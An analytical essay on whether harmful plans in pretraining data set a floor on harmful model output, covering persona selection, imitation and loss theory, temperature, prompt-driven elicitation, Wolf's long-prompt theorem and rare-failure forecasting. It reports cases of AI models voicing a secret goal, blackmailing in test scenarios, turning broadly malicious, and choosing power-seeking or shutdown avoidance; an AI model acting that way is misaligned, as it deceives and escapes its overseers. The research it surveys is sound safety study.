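Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns during pretraining to simulate a wide range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. They call this the persona selection model and do not claim it is new.

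An earlier essay by a writer called Janus described language models as simulators. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with an anecdote about a user who asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The model was completing a text both times, but the second text included a cleverer character.

The same reasoning applies to good and bad conduct. Let P(c | x) be the probability that the model plays character c when given prompt x, and let h(x, c) be the probability that this character responds harmfully. The probability of a harmful response to the prompt, h(x), is then the sum of P(c | x) × h(x, c) over all characters the model might play.

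Suppose that a villain would respond harmfully 60 per cent of the time and a conscientious assistant 0.01 per cent of the time. If the prompt leaves a 1 per cent chance that the speaker is a villain, the model's overall rate of harmful responses is about 0.61 per cent, nearly all of it from the villain. If post-training cuts that chance to one in 100,000, the rate falls to about 0.011 per cent, very little of it from the villain. Halving the number of villains in the corpus might roughly halve the rate in the first case, but it would do little to lower the rate when a prompt asks for a villain by name.

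On this view, villains matter when the context calls for one, as when a novelist wants dialogue for a blackmailer, or when the model represents the Assistant itself as one. The first case is usually harmless, so the argument about a minimum rate of harm depends mainly on the second.

Some evidence ties an assistant's misconduct to what the model knows about bad characters. Marks and colleagues cite a study of versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that had become broadly malicious after further training on a narrow kind of bad example. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger in these versions, and adjusting it increased or reduced the bad behaviour. The same pattern is active when the model reads quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. This does not show that fewer bad characters would have meant less misconduct, because a model may need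 only a few examples to learn this type of character.

In another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had not been trained on any examples of Pangolin doing so. A description of an assistant can thus work somewhat like an instruction to it, and much fiction describes AI systems as murderous.

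A third example is less convincing. When asked how it differed from other assistants, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote that its secret goal was making paperclips, a stock example in accounts of AI takeover. But the testers had written the start of the reply, which mentioned taking care not to reveal a secret goal. That opening already presented the Assistant as a schemer, so the pretraining text supplied only the particular goal. Kutasov and colleagues give a related explanation for blackmail in fictional test scenarios, and Tice and colleagues tested the general idea by changing how much text about AI a corpus contained.

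The implied author can also make a model dangerous. Marks and colleagues consider a model that writes the Assistant as a decent character in a story of corruption, like the television series *Breaking Bad*. The Assistant would start with no bad intentions, so examining its character would not reveal the danger.

### Where selection falls short

Post-training seems to do more than choose a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, outside any conversation between a user and the Assistant, and it always changed the subject. A pure predictor of web text would have continued the list. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains, and say that some of it may come from the underlying model's own goals rather than a character's.

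Role-play tests by Yi and colleagues suggest that models play villains especially badly. The researchers asked leading models to act out scenes and had other models mark them down for every lapse in character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Deceit and manipulation were among the traits the models played worst, and the models often replaced them with crude aggression.

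Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training. But they compared finished assistants, so some of the difference may arise because subtle villains are harder to write. If they are right, post-training selects among characters and also weakens the ones it doesn't select. A villain in the corpus would then affect the finished assistant's behaviour less than the base model's.

### Stories in which the plan fails

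Villains in fiction usually lose, so a model that continues thrillers accurately will write the arrest as well as the crime. Its training data also includes many narrators who disapprove of the villain. Fiction might therefore teach a model that harmful plans end badly.

This is weaker reassurance than it seems. A character whose plan fails in the last chapter has still attempted it, and an AI agent that attempted a fraud and got caught would count as dangerous. Training may also separate the plan from its failure. In the experiments of Wettig and colleagues, the models trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens, while the stories in the larger and harder fan-fiction test set averaged about 7,900. A model trained this way would often get the plan in one stretch and the punishment in another, with nothing to connect them. Larger models usually train on longer stretches, but few novels fit into one.

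The fictional frame gives better grounds for hope. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying, who learns to bully, with a child praised for playing a bully in a school play, who learns to act. They use the comparison to explain why, in post-training, models trained to write insecure code became broadly malicious, but models trained on the same code did not if the user had explicitly asked for insecure code. A novel may similarly teach a model about performance, because the context explains why the bad behaviour is there. But nobody has shown that pretraining on novels works the same way, and a passage from the middle of a book may give little sign that it is fiction.

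Stories also teach a model to recognise harm. An assistant that has read about confidence tricksters can better warn a user about a suspicious letter. Marks and colleagues add a benefit for people who inspect models. If an assistant's deceit produces the same internal activity as the deceit of characters in the training text, inspectors can use stories about liars to find that activity, then watch for it while the assistant works. A model that had worked out how to deceive on its own might be harder to catch.

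### A thriller with a workable fraud

Suppose a thriller has a chapter in which a charming accountant defrauds a charity. The scheme would work in real life, and the author explains it in full. The police arrest the accountant twenty chapters later.

The counts described so far would mostly miss this chapter, even though it is harmful planning content. WebOrganizer would probably file it as creative writing about finance and business. The chapter contains no violence to warn readers about, and a toxicity labeller may well miss it too.

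According to the persona selection model, training on the chapter mainly makes the language model better at portraying fraudsters. It will write a better fraudster for a novelist, but its answer to a customer's question about an invoice should not change unless something in the conversation suggests that the assistant is a fraudster. Those who stress the benefits of fiction would add that the chapter helps the model recognise such a fraud when a trustee describes one.

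Neither view covers the method itself. A user could ask for it without mentioning a character, and the model might explain it in a textbook's neutral tone. This is a capability, and it hardly depends on the fictional setting. An auditors' handbook describing the real scheme would teach the method just as well, so removing thrillers would do little to keep it from a model also trained on the handbook.

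The two views conflict most clearly over an AI agent that keeps a charity's books and discovers that nobody checks them. The situation resembles the opening of the chapter, and that resemblance may make the model more likely to play the accountant. But a model that has read the chapter can also see that unchecked books make fraud easy, and may report the problem. An auditor and an embezzler would notice the same gap, so what the agent does also depends on which of them the model takes itself to be.

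To test how much the rest of the story matters, researchers could train otherwise identical models on the same thrillers, with and without the chapters in which the criminals are caught. They could then give each model the bookkeeping job. If models learn restraint from those chapters, the ones trained on the full books should steal less often.

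## Why a perfect imitator copies the rate, and why a real one need not

Premise 2 is that a model trained on a corpus will write harmful plans about as often as they appear in it. This follows from the definition of the log loss if the model imitates its corpus perfectly. But real models imitate imperfectly, and a low loss guarantees very little about how often they write any rare kind of text.

### Exact imitation

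The loss on a document x is the sum of the losses on its tokens. This sum equals ln(1/Q(x)), where ln is the natural logarithm and Q(x) is the probability that the model, given no prompt, would write exactly x. A program that predicts the next token can therefore also generate whole documents, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) points out.

Let P(x) be the share of document x in the data. The average loss per document is then the sum of P(x) × ln(1/Q(x)) over all documents, and it has two parts:

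average loss = entropy of the data + KL divergence of Q from P

The entropy measures how inherently unpredictable the text is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes it as the part of the loss that remains no matter how large the model and its training data become. The KL divergence is the avoidable part. It is never negative, and it is zero only if Q(x) equals P(x) for every document. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore has the same distribution as its data.

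Let p be the share of the data that belongs to any given class of documents, such as harmful planning content. The chance that the model writes a document in this class is the sum of Q(x) over the class. For a perfect imitator, this equals the sum of P(x) over the class, which is p. If 1 per cent of the documents in the data contain a harmful plan, so will 1 per cent of the documents the model writes.

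The result holds whether the model has understood its corpus or memorised it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model that only repeats training documents chosen at random. That model would also produce harmful plans at the rate p.

To copy the rate p, a perfect imitator must start without a prompt, because a prompt can raise or lower the rate, and it must sample tokens from its unaltered probabilities. Here p is the share of harmful planning text in the training data after any filtering and repetition.

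### What a small error allows

Suppose a model is slightly worse than perfect, with an avoidable loss of e per document, and that it writes the class at some rate q instead of p. To find out how far q can be from p, sort all documents into two bins, those in the class and those outside it. Sorting discards information, so it can only reduce the KL divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. The divergence between the two-bin versions is therefore at most e:

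p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ e

The table gives the left-hand side, in nats, for a class that makes up 1 per cent of the data. A nat is the counterpart of a bit for natural logarithms.

| Rate at which the model writes the class (q) | Compared with the data | Cost in nats per document |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times too often | 0.071 |
| 2% | Twice too often | 0.003 |
| 1% | Correct | 0 |
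| 0.5% | Half as often | 0.002 |
| 0.1% | 10 times too rarely | 0.014 |
| One in a million | 10,000 times too rarely | 0.082 |
| One in a trillion | 10 billion times too rarely | 0.22 |
| 0 | Never | Infinite |

A rate of exactly zero makes the average loss infinite, because the model gives zero probability to documents that do occur, and even one of them is enough. Above zero, the loss rises only with the logarithm of the error. Each further tenfold cut in q adds about 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023 nats, so a rate far too small to matter in practice adds little to the loss.

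These costs are tiny beside the loss of a real model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss per token, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate their work, gives as

1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

where N is the number of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens. The first term estimates the entropy of the text and the other two estimate the avoidable loss. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a total of 1.92 nats per token, of which 0.23 is avoidable. A page of 1,000 tokens then costs about 1,920 nats in all, including about 227 that a perfect model would save. The replication arrived at significantly different values for two of the formula's numbers, so these figures are rough. Even so, writing harmful plans ten times too rarely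 would add less than a thousandth of 1 per cent to the loss on the page.

If e is 227 nats, the inequality allows q to be so small that more than 9,000 zeros follow the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. The log loss therefore rules out a rate of zero but hardly constrains the size of the rate, whereas premise 2 requires a rate similar to p.

Real models may still have non-negligible rates. The inequality covers the worst case, in which all of the model's avoidable loss comes from misjudging one class. In practice, most of those 227 nats come from mispredicting names, facts and turns of phrase. Training also puts some pressure on the model to correct a wrong rate. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a model gets the average of some property of its text wrong, reweighting its output to correct that average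 also lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues use a related argument to conclude that training should remove such an error wherever the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

If a model writes harmful plans at a rate of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, correcting the rate would save the 0.014 nats shown in the table. That is a weak incentive, about one part in 16,000 of what the model could still gain elsewhere. The model would also need a fairly simple way to make all harmful plans more likely at once, and it is unclear whether it has one for plans as varied as ransom notes and palace intrigues.

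### How closely real models copy

Models copy the proportions of broad kinds of text fairly well. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) wanted to estimate what undisclosed corpora contain from what the models write. They gave each base model only the marker that opens a document, collected 5,000 to 10,000 texts from it and used a classifier to sort these into web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing. Where the composition of the training data was known, the share of web text in the output correlated with its share in the data at 0.916. Finer features of style, such as sentence length, matched less well.

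This only loosely supports premise 2. A correlation of 0.916 could also arise if every model produced web text at half the rate found in its training data. Web text is a huge category, and a model that matches its rate well may still be inaccurate for a category that makes up a thousandth of the corpus.

Researchers could test the premise directly on a model with an open corpus. They could generate 100,000 documents from the base model without a prompt, then have the same labeller count the harmful plans in these and in 100,000 training documents. If about 1 per cent of documents contained such plans, each measured rate would have a standard error of only about 0.03 percentage points. The labeller would make many of the same mistakes on both sets, so its errors would partly cancel in the comparison.

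Experiments on rare text show that language models underestimate some probabilities and overestimate others. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained one model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could calculate the probability of every sentence exactly. They then trained other models on a million sentences of this language. The new models gave too little probability to the language's own sentences, especially the rarest, and too much to garbled ones. More training data reduced these errors but did not remove them.

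The experiment concerns individual sentences, so it does not establish that the rarity of harmful plans makes models write too few of them. A model can give each real example of a class too little probability and still produce the class at the right rate. For example, it might give every real ransom note half its proper probability and give the other half to ransom notes that nobody has written. If it gave those unwritten notes more than that half, q would exceed p.

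*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) reports that the output of three families of base models was less varied than their training data. The researchers gave the models the first three to five tokens of a passage and compared the two to four tokens the models generated next with the real ones. For the OLMo models, the real continuations were as varied as a set of 339 clearly distinct outputs, and the generated ones were as varied as a set of 297. The gap appeared even when the researchers sampled from the models' unaltered probabilities. A model that favours common continuations will probably produce some rare ones too seldom, and these may include harmful plans.

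Over longer stretches of text, the error goes the other way. For *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models continue encyclopedia articles, amateur stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The output grew steadily more unpredictable, while human text did not. A model always continues genuine text in training but continues its own output in use, so one odd token can disrupt what follows. Larger models were hardly better at articles and stories. The researchers estimate that cutting the error tenfold could take ten billion times as much data.

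This kind of drift could make a model write harmful plans more or less often. A story that wanders may turn violent without any cause in the plot, but a plan has to stay coherent for many sentences, and a model that has drifted is likely to lose that coherence.

A model can also write harmful plans more often than they appear in its corpus, which matters if the corpus is filtered. If developers removed every harmful plan, p would be zero, and writing such plans at rate q would add ln(1/(1 − q)) to the loss, which is roughly q when q is small. A rate of 0.1 per cent would add 0.001 nats per document. Perfect filtering would therefore remove the infinite penalty for never writing a harmful plan, but training would put very little pressure on the model to stop producing them.

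### What temperature does to the rate

After training, developers usually adjust the draw with a setting called the temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the model has two options for the next token, a harmful one at 1 per cent and a harmless one at 99 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which lowers the harmful option to about 0.01 per cent. At a temperature of 2, it takes square roots before rescaling, which raises the harmful option to about 9 per cent. Some programs also discard the least likely tokens. A program that keeps the most likely tokens only until their combined probability reaches 95 per cent would never pick the harmful option here, because the harmless one already exceeds that limit.

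Lowering the temperature may not bring a harmful behaviour below its inherited rate, because temperature acts on single tokens and such behaviour seldom depends on just one. The table shows four ways a behaviour could have an overall rate of about 1 per cent.

| How the behaviour arises | Rate at temperature 1 | Rate at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One choice: a harmful opening at 1%, a harmless one at 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
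| Two choices in a row, with the harmful option at 10% each time | 1% | 0.015% |
| Seven choices in a row, with the option that leads to harm at 52% each time | 1.03% | 1.3% |
| One choice: a harmful opening at 1%, and 198 harmless ones at 0.5% each | 1% | 2.0% |

In the third row, a clerk in a story might stay late, notice the safe, try the handle and so on. Each step is slightly more likely than its alternative, so a lower temperature makes the theft more likely. In the fourth row, harmless behaviour is far more common overall, but it has so many possible openings that each is less likely than the harmful opening. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) discusses the general problem that many strings of words can describe the same event, so the probability of any one string is a poor guide to the probability of the event.

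Even sharpening the probabilities of whole texts would not solve this. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that applying a low temperature token by token differs from raising the probability of each complete text to the corresponding power. To adapt their example, suppose the clerk steals the money with a probability of 40 per cent, and that story has only one ending. The clerk leaves the money with a probability of 60 per cent, and that story has two endings, each at 30 per cent. A temperature of 0.5 at the first token lowers the rate of theft from 40 to 31 per cent. Squaring the probabilities of the three complete stories raises it to 47 per cent, because the theft is the most likely single story.

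### A floor for factual errors

Other theoretical work does prove a non-negligible minimum rate for one kind of bad output: hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. This minimum holds even if every statement in the training data is true.

Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model cannot work out from other facts. Suppose 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training data concern a birthday that appears there only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing says that the chance of the next item being new is close to the share of items seen exactly once. So about a fifth of further birthday statements would concern birthdays the model has not seen.

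A calibrated model's probabilities match real frequencies, so it must give about 20 per cent of its probability to unseen birthday statements. But it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to false statements.

The proof relies on several assumptions. The training documents are independent draws from a source that does not change, each contains at most one such fact, and none contains an error. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, and after training no unseen statement is likelier to be true than any other. Under these conditions, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

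hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − two small corrections

The corrections shrink as the training set grows and as false statements outnumber true ones by a wider margin. Kalai and Vempala also describe a simple calibrated method that hallucinates at a rate no higher than the share of facts seen once, so no general proof could raise this minimum much.

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know". For the birthdays, with 100 million training examples, their corrections come to about 2 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would answer wrongly at least 18 per cent of the time. They derive this bound from a more general theorem about a test in which half the texts are valid, half are random errors, and the model must tell them apart by the probability it assigns to each. The rate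 at which the model writes errors is at least about twice its error rate on this test, again minus miscalibration and a correction.

One objection is that an assistant doesn't need to be calibrated in this sense. Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that lands on heads more often than tails. A program that estimates the distribution should write "heads" as often as the coin lands on heads, while a program meant to predict the next toss correctly should always write "heads". An assistant is usually more like the second program.

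Kalai and colleagues accept the point and say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated. They cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

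### Why the theorem does not carry over to harmful plans

The birthday result does not show that a calibrated model must sometimes commit fraud, because it depends on the model being unable to tell true statements from false ones. A ransom note, by contrast, is easy to tell from a wedding invitation. If a model trained on harmless text could reliably make such distinctions, the general theorem would give a minimum rate of harmful output close to zero.

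Some harms are harder to recognise. A genuine bank message and a fraudulent copy may differ only in the telephone number, which is the sort of arbitrary fact that a model invents. A model that made up a number could send a customer to a stranger. This harm would be an error, not a plan, and it would not depend on how many fraud scripts the corpus contained.

The theorem also doesn't cover copying, the mechanism that premise 2 relies on. Kalai and colleagues discuss copied errors separately, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and don't treat them formally because they consider the point self-evident. Deleting every harmful plan from the training data would remove the rate that a perfect imitator copies, but deleting every false statement would not remove the minimum rate of hallucinations, because the proof already assumes error-free data.

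## How the rate depends on the prompt and on the scale of use

People nearly always give a model a prompt, so the share of harmful plans in the whole training corpus is a poor guide to what the model will do in any one conversation. The overall rate of dangerous behaviour in use is an average over prompts, and two models with the same average can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

Suppose users ask for help with writing in 99 per cent of requests, and ask an agent to pay invoices from a company's bank account in the other 1 per cent. Model A misbehaves only when it writes, and model B only when it handles money.

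| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to writing requests | 0.101% | 0% |
| Harmful responses to payment requests | 0% | 10% |
| Overall rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful responses per million requests | 1,000 nasty passages | 1,000 dishonest payments |
| Overall rate if payments grow to 10% of requests | 0.09% | 1% |

Customers can delete a nasty passage, but they may struggle to recover a dishonest payment. The models' averages also diverge once customers let them handle more of their payments. A developer who knew only that harmful plans made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus could not predict which of these models training would produce.

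OpenAI has measured large differences of this kind in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that 13.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic contained disallowed violent content. On a set of real prompts that had previously made models misbehave, the rate was 16.9 per cent, over 1,200 times as high. For non-violent wrongdoing, the rate was higher in ordinary traffic (11.4 per 100,000) than on those prompts (0.0 per cent). A newer model can evidently respond safely to prompts that made earlier models misbehave and still fail on others, so even a deliberately hard test does not give an upper limit on the rate in use.

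For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more over the life of one model than between successive models, although OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during those periods.

### What base models write after risky openings

Those figures come from finished assistants. To study base models, Mendu and colleagues built a test called HAVOC from the web pages in their audit, which had labelled 2 to 4 per cent of pages toxic. They used a language model to extract 10,376 short passages about known harms and to cut each one where the continuation seemed most likely to be toxic. Six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then continued each opening for up to 200 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The continuations were classified with the same labeller as the web pages. The table gives the percentage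 labelled toxic, averaged over the six models.

| Kind of harm | After safe openings | After topical openings | After toxic openings | After all openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 1.0 | 7.3 | 64.8 | 3.7 |
| Illegal activities | 2.0 | 10.5 | 73.8 | 5.5 |
| Any of the five harms | 9.6 | 12.3 | 76.2 | 26.8 |

The middle column must exclude safe openings, although Mendu and colleagues define it as safe and topical openings together. For hate and violence, the rate after all openings is 3.7 per cent, lower than both the 7.3 per cent in the middle column and the 64.8 per cent after toxic openings. If those two groups covered all the openings, the overall rate would lie between their rates, but the safe openings pull it below both. The bottom row would add up under either definition, and under either one about a quarter of the openings are toxic.

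That quarter accounts for most of the overall figure of 26.8 per cent. If only 2 per cent of the openings had been toxic and the rest safe, the same models would have scored about 11 per cent. Even 11 per cent would not be a natural rate, because the team chose and cut the openings to maximise the risk.

The two lower figures in the bottom row may be largely labelling errors. The labeller's published accuracy on short texts implies that it wrongly flags about 16 per cent of harmless ones, more than the 9.6 and 12.3 per cent it flagged here. In one published example, a passage claiming that microwave ovens cause cancer continues with an irrelevant remark about European women being reserved, and the labeller called the response toxic.

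The 76 per cent figure has a different weakness. The labeller judged each toxic opening together with its continuation, so a harmless continuation could still count as a failure. The gap between 76 and 10 per cent therefore probably exaggerates how much the opening changes what the models write.

An older test avoids this problem by scoring what the models wrote. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit and cut each in half. Because toxic sentences are rare online, it drew 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity. Five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, each wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every first half. An automatic scorer then rated the continuations for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language rather than harmful planning.

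When GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations of each opening, at least one was toxic for 88 per cent of toxic openings and 48 per cent of non-toxic ones. Without an opening, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 33 per cent. These figures are not comparable with HAVOC's, which count a single continuation. The 33 per cent chance corresponds to about 1.6 per cent for each text. By the same calculation, the average rate per continuation is at least 2.6 per cent after non-toxic openings and at least 8.1 per cent after toxic ones. Both are minimums because the risk varies between openings, and a few very risky openings raise the average rate more than they raise the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation.

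The opening can outweigh an instruction about style. CTRL, one of the five models, accepts a marker for writing in the style of Wikipedia. With only that marker as a prompt, its worst output was much milder than with the marker for ordinary web text. But when a non-toxic opening was added, it produced at least one toxic continuation 44 per cent of the time with the Wikipedia marker and 50 per cent with the web-text marker.

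Gehman and colleagues also found 1,225 prompts after which all five models wrote something severely toxic at least once. Many of these prompts were themselves toxic, but the innocuous ones often contained an opening quotation mark. A quotation mark introduces a new speaker, so this fits the view that the danger depends on which character the model is playing.

### The same request in other words

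Small changes in wording also matter for safety-trained models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without attempting trickery. The estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million for one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, but 19 per cent for the riskiest of its 25 paraphrases.

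Measuring a chance of one in a million directly would take millions of responses. Angell and colleagues instead altered the model so that it misbehaved more often and collected responses from the altered version. They weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so a response that the alteration had made a thousand times more likely counted as a thousandth of a response. On most requests, the estimates from 1,000 such responses agreed with those from 10,000 responses from the original model.

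The researchers also show that an ordinary test can miss a low rate of harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely response. When it responded to each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. However, this second figure is very sensitive to errors by the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63 per cent of requests even if the model never gave any.

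### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf's theorem concerns the worst prompt that anyone could find. It treats the model's distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the model receives any prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The theorem needs α to be above zero, and it makes two further assumptions:

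1. Whatever text comes first, the bad component's next sentence has an average score no higher than some negative number γ.
2. The components stay distinguishable. When the bad component writes a text, the logarithm of the ratio between each new sentence's probability under P₋ and its probability under P₊ is on average more than some positive number β.

Then for any margin ε above zero, however small, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

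(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which component produced the text. Each sentence that is likelier under the bad component multiplies the odds of that component by about e^β. With enough such sentences, the odds favour the bad component however small its starting weight, and the model continues as that component would.

From experiments with Llama models, Wolf estimates that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. If ln(1/α) is 18 (α is about one in 66 million), β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough. If α is one in ten trillion, with the same β and ε, seven are enough. The length depends on the logarithm of α, so making the bad component a hundred times rarer adds less than one sentence. Wolf suggests treating the components as different sources of training text. On that interpretation, reducing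 the amount of bad text would do little against a determined adversary unless it removed the bad component or made it harder to distinguish from the others.

Under the theorem's assumptions, a prompt can bring out any behaviour that has a non-zero probability. Summaries often leave out these assumptions, but the claim can be false without them. For example, if a model writes a rude sentence one time in 100, regardless of what came before, no prompt can make rudeness more likely. This model has no persistently rude component, because the chance of a run of rude sentences shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

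Separability is the most doubtful assumption for real models. Any distribution can be split into two components, but the theorem requires one that keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the other however long the text becomes. Well-behaved authors can also write harmful text, as when an advice columnist prints a threatening letter in full before explaining how to report it. If the well-behaved component includes many such authors, the letter is weak evidence for the bad component, and β may be small or shrink as the text gets longer.

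Wolf could not extract the components of a real model, so used separately trained models as stand-ins. The resulting estimates predicted that Llama 2 13B Chat would become disagreeable after three sentences of prompting, and it did so after roughly that many. This supports the mechanism for one model and a mild trait. It is weaker evidence about elaborate plans, because the theorem applies only to the next sentence, and a model could write one bad sentence and then stop.

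The theorem also leaves out how often people send such a prompt. If only one conversation in a billion contains one, and the model always fails after it, those failures add one in a billion to the overall rate. The theorem does not cover a separate program that checks the model's output before the user sees it, either.

### Forecasting the rare case

A developer who tests 1,000 requests will probably see nothing of a failure that occurs once in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from each request by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour. This is the h(x) of earlier sections. They forecast the riskiest requests in a large deployment as follows:

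1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test request.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of test requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the rarest requests expected in use, such as the top one in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

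The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. The line implies that −ln p for the riskiest request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the elicitation probability is 0.03 per cent for the riskiest of 100 requests and 0.25 per cent for the riskiest of 1,000, the forecast is about 1.2 per cent for the riskiest of 10,000 and 3.8 per cent for the riskiest of 100,000.

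Jones and colleagues tested the method on machine-written requests for instructions involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and the base models they were built on, they used 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50, averaged on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for the simpler method.

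An average error of a factor of 50 is large, but a developer can still tell a risk of one in a billion from one in a thousand. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key words, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

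The method also works without a malicious user. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as an assistant in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points on questions where the bad choice was not the more likely one under any of the test instructions, which is where developers most need a forecast.

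All of this assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, stress that the probability of a rare failure depends on both the model and the set of prompts. Their estimates of how often models wrote extremely long or repetitive answers varied substantially with how they generated random prompts.

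A forecast can also fail if the worst behaviour has a separate cause that the test never triggers. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for this. If one request in a million triggers that cause, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none of 1,000 test requests will trigger it but at least one of 10 million real requests will. The ten highest test scores would then come only from ordinary failures, and a forecast extrapolated from them would miss the worst behaviour.

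### From rates to events

OpenAI has announced that its models reach more than one billion active users, according to CTV News. If a billion users each made one request a week and one response in a hundred million were dangerous, there would be 10 dangerous responses a week, or about 520 a year.

The table gives the same calculation for other rates. Its last column shows how many randomly chosen requests a developer would have to test without failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was lower than the rate in that row.

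| Rate of dangerous responses | Expected events a week | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 300 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1, or one every ten weeks | 30 billion |

Williams and colleagues test new models by having them answer real conversations from an earlier model's users. They note that even a million such conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10 per cent.

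One request per user is a conservative assumption. Angell and colleagues estimate that language models receive billions of requests a day. At a rate of one dangerous response per hundred million requests, two billion requests would produce 20 dangerous responses daily.

The events may not be spread evenly over users. All 10 a week could come from one kind of request that makes up a millionth of all requests and goes wrong 1 per cent of the time. If a popular new product made that kind of request a hundred times as common, the number of events would rise to 1,000 a week, even if nobody changed the model or its training data.

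A non-zero rate can be too low to matter even at large scale. If the model trained only on gardening manuals had a one in 10³⁰ chance of writing a ransom note per request, then at a billion requests a week the first note would appear after about 19 billion billion years on average.

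## How post-training changes the inherited rate

Post-training with rewards can cut the rate of a behaviour that a base model inherited from its corpus by a factor of thousands, but only in the situations the training covers.

### Reward training as reweighting

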